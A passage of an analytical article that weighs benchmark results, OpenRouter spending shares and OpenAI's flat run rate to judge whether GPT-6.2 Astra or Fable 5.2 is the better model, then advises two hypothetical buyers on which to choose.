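The margin of error is wide. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error of the average gap would be 7.5 points. The 95% interval would run from about zero to 34 points.

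Even so, these tasks are much closer to the judge's question than the benchmarks are, and Fable's 17-point lead would be surprising if Astra were the better model. If such a result is three times as likely when Fable is better, the judge's probability that Astra is better falls to 25%. The test also shows that someone still has to check the work of either model, whichever is better.

### Spending on OpenRouter

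In the week to 3 December, GPT-6.2 Astra took 5.9% of customers' estimated spending on OpenRouter. GPT-6 Astra had taken 23.9% the same number of days after its release. Huxiu credits both estimates to 06.ai, an outside tracking site, so a buyer should compare them with OpenRouter's own data before relying on them.

A drop from 23.9% to 5.9% looks like a rejection, but part of it may be a discount. OpenAI said that Astra cost less than a third as much per task as its predecessor on two benchmarks. If customers had given the new model as much work as the old one at a third of the cost, and spent the same on everything else, its share would have been

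$$\frac{23.9/3}{23.9/3+76.1}\approx 9.5\%$$

On the same assumptions, a share of 5.9% means that GPT-6.2 Astra was doing about 60% as much work as GPT-6 Astra had done, rather than a quarter as much. This is still a decline. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the saving on ordinary jobs may differ from the saving on benchmarks.

GPT-6.2 Astra also faced tougher competition than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Its figure is from its sixteenth day. At that age, GPT-6 Astra wasn't yet competing with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which came out nineteen days after it and took 33.4% of spending in its fourth week. GPT-6.2 Astra competed with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 from the start, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day after its launch. Some customers may also have chosen Sol, which OpenAI said came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one coding benchmark at about a fifth of the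 cost.

The way OpenAI released the two models doesn't explain the drop and, if anything, should have given the newer model the higher share. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a gradual release in September, starting with a limited set of organisations. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached subscribers and API customers on the same day.

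The judge learns from this that Astra was less attractive than its predecessor had been to customers who are mostly small software developers. This is only mild evidence that Astra is worse than Fable, so the judge might move from 25% to 23%.

### A flat run rate

OpenAI ended November with a run rate of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. According to Forlini, The Wall Street Journal reported these figures from anonymous sources and at least partly blamed GPT-6.2's poor reception.

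The dates don't fit that explanation well. GPT-6.2 was on sale for only the last 14 of the 61 days in October and November, so it didn't keep October's sales flat.

GPT-6.2 could have contributed to the missed target if OpenAI had been counting on a popular launch. An October report said OpenAI expected a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. Steady percentage growth from $50 billion to $70 billion over the quarter would have produced $62.5 billion by the end of November, and $50 billion is 20% below that. On the same path, the run rate would already have been $59.4 billion the day before the launch. If sales were flat throughout, about three-quarters of the shortfall had built up before GPT-6.2 appeared. The model could account for more of the shortfall if OpenAI had planned for most of the growth to come after the launch.

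Other explanations fit the dates better:

- Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 at 40% of the price of Fable 5.1, and on 13 October Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price.
- Anthropic's run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion during October. Customers were still spending more on AI, but the extra money wasn't going to OpenAI.
- OpenAI had been releasing cheaper models of its own, so its customers may have been doing more work for the same money.
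- In September OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its strongest model for safety research, which it later said had cost it competitively.

The size of the problem is also uncertain. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its run rate. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes a method that combines subscription income with a year's projected usage. If OpenAI used sales for the whole of November, more than half the days counted came before the launch. Because the sources are anonymous, readers also can't tell whether they had seen sales for each model or were guessing at the cause.

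OpenAI replied that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. This may well be true, but that quarter ended on 30 September, just before the flat period began, so the doubling neither contradicts the report nor explains it.

None of this changes the 23%, because OpenAI's total covers all its products and Astra's predecessor was the current model for most of the period.

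### Two buyers

The 23% applies to long professional tasks in general, so a buyer should use the parts of the evidence that resemble its own work. The furniture firm wants drafts of short letters, which clerks will check, while a software company wants an agent to work on its code unsupervised overnight.

| Evidence | Furniture firm | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| Launch examples | Astra can produce polished documents | Astra can produce good websites and code |
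| Testers' complaints | Check the drafts for confusing wording | Test for loops and abandoned jobs before buying |
| Benchmarks | Both models are probably capable enough | Fable has the advantage on coding |
| Epoch's tasks | Little bearing on short letters | Favours Fable, with a person checking the results |
| OpenRouter spending | No bearing on letters | Slightly against Astra |
| OpenAI's revenue | No bearing | No bearing |

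The software company should try Fable 5.2 first, with Opus 5.5 as a cheaper alternative. Fable's cost per task, $26.54, would pay for only 16 minutes of repairs by an engineer who costs $100 an hour. Astra's lower cost would matter only if it were nearly as reliable as Fable.

The evidence gives the furniture firm no reason to prefer Fable, and comparing Astra with Sol may be more useful. Suppose each letter takes 3,000 tokens of input and 1,200 of output, including the model's reasoning. For 2,000 complaints a month, Astra then costs $144 and Sol costs $36. If a clerk earns $30 an hour and takes ten minutes to rewrite a bad draft, each rewrite costs $5. Astra would therefore need to write 22 more good letters a month than Sol to cover the extra $108, an improvement of about one percentage point. A test on 480 complaints can't reliably detect a gap that small. If the two models score about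 the same, the managers should choose the one that makes fewer mistakes with refunds.

The software company could change its mind after a fairly small experiment. It could take fifty finished jobs from its own records, run the released version of Astra and Fable 5.2 on each several times, and have engineers record how long the repairs take. Another round of Epoch's tasks, with several attempts at each, would also help, as would OpenRouter's figures for programming customers still using Astra in the spring. For the furniture firm, a few hundred marked drafts from its own mail would be better evidence than everything published about Astra so far.
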